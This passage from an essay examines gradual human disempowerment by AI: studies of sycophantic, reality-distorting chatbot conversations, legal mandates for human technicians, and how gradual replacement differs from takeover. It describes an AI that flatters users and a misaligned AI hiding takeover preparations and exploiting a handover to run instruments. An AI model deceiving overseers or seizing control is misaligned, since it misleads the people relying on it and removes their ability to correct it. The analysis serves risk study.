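Sharma and colleagues have measured something similar in individuals. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in 1,000. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe risks of disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, for reasons the researchers couldn't establish. Users gave conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. Chats about relationships and health are very different from a weather service's work, but if managers also prefer an AI that tells them what they want to hear, their satisfaction with its reports is poor evidence that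 the reports are true.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect a gradual loss of control until they have already given up their authority. It calls for a formal definition of disempowerment and suggests long-term studies. If researchers let AI systems collect and summarize the data for these studies, they could lose control in the same gradual, unnoticed way, so people would have to do at least some of that work themselves.

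### Dependence by law

A law could require companies to employ human technicians even after robots can do the same work. The technicians would still have less leverage than they had before the robots, because companies could use robots illegally, lobby against the law or move abroad. In the earlier bargaining example, robots raised the company's fallback from 60 to 90, so the law would fully restore the technicians' position only if breaking it cost the company at least 30 on average. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, the fine would have to be at least 60.

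Much of the leverage would also pass to whoever enforced the law. A government could suspend the requirement during a war, or threaten to suspend it whenever the technicians caused trouble. Companies might obey in name only. A laboratory could meet its legal duty by employing someone to press a button whenever the AI told them to, and Mowshowitz expects many people to agree to act as fronts for AI systems.

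One advantage of legal dependence is that politicians have to repeal the requirement to end it openly, which gives people a chance to object. Technical dependence ends without a vote, as soon as someone invents a good substitute. A legal requirement might therefore be more useful for slowing the change and drawing attention to it than for giving technicians a strong bargaining position.

### How this differs from a takeover

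The takeover debate concerns whether an AI would seize instruments that people run, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument raises the question of whether people would still be running them. An AI planning a takeover would try to hide its preparations, whereas companies and governments would replace their staff fairly openly, through budgets, contracts and hiring plans. People could start tracking this change now by counting how many stations can work without AI and how many people know how to run them. The change would still be difficult to address because most of the individual decisions would look sensible.

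A gradual handover would also make a takeover easier. As companies replaced technicians, there would be fewer people who might notice something wrong. By the time a misaligned AI was ready to act, it might already be operating most of the instruments under contract, so it would not need to capture them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests postponing most work on gradual problems, because people will understand them better once they appear and can use AI to help solve them. This is reasonable advice for problems people would notice, such as falling wages or a flood of AI-made entertainment, but it is riskier for measurement, because people who have lost their independent readings may not notice the next problem.
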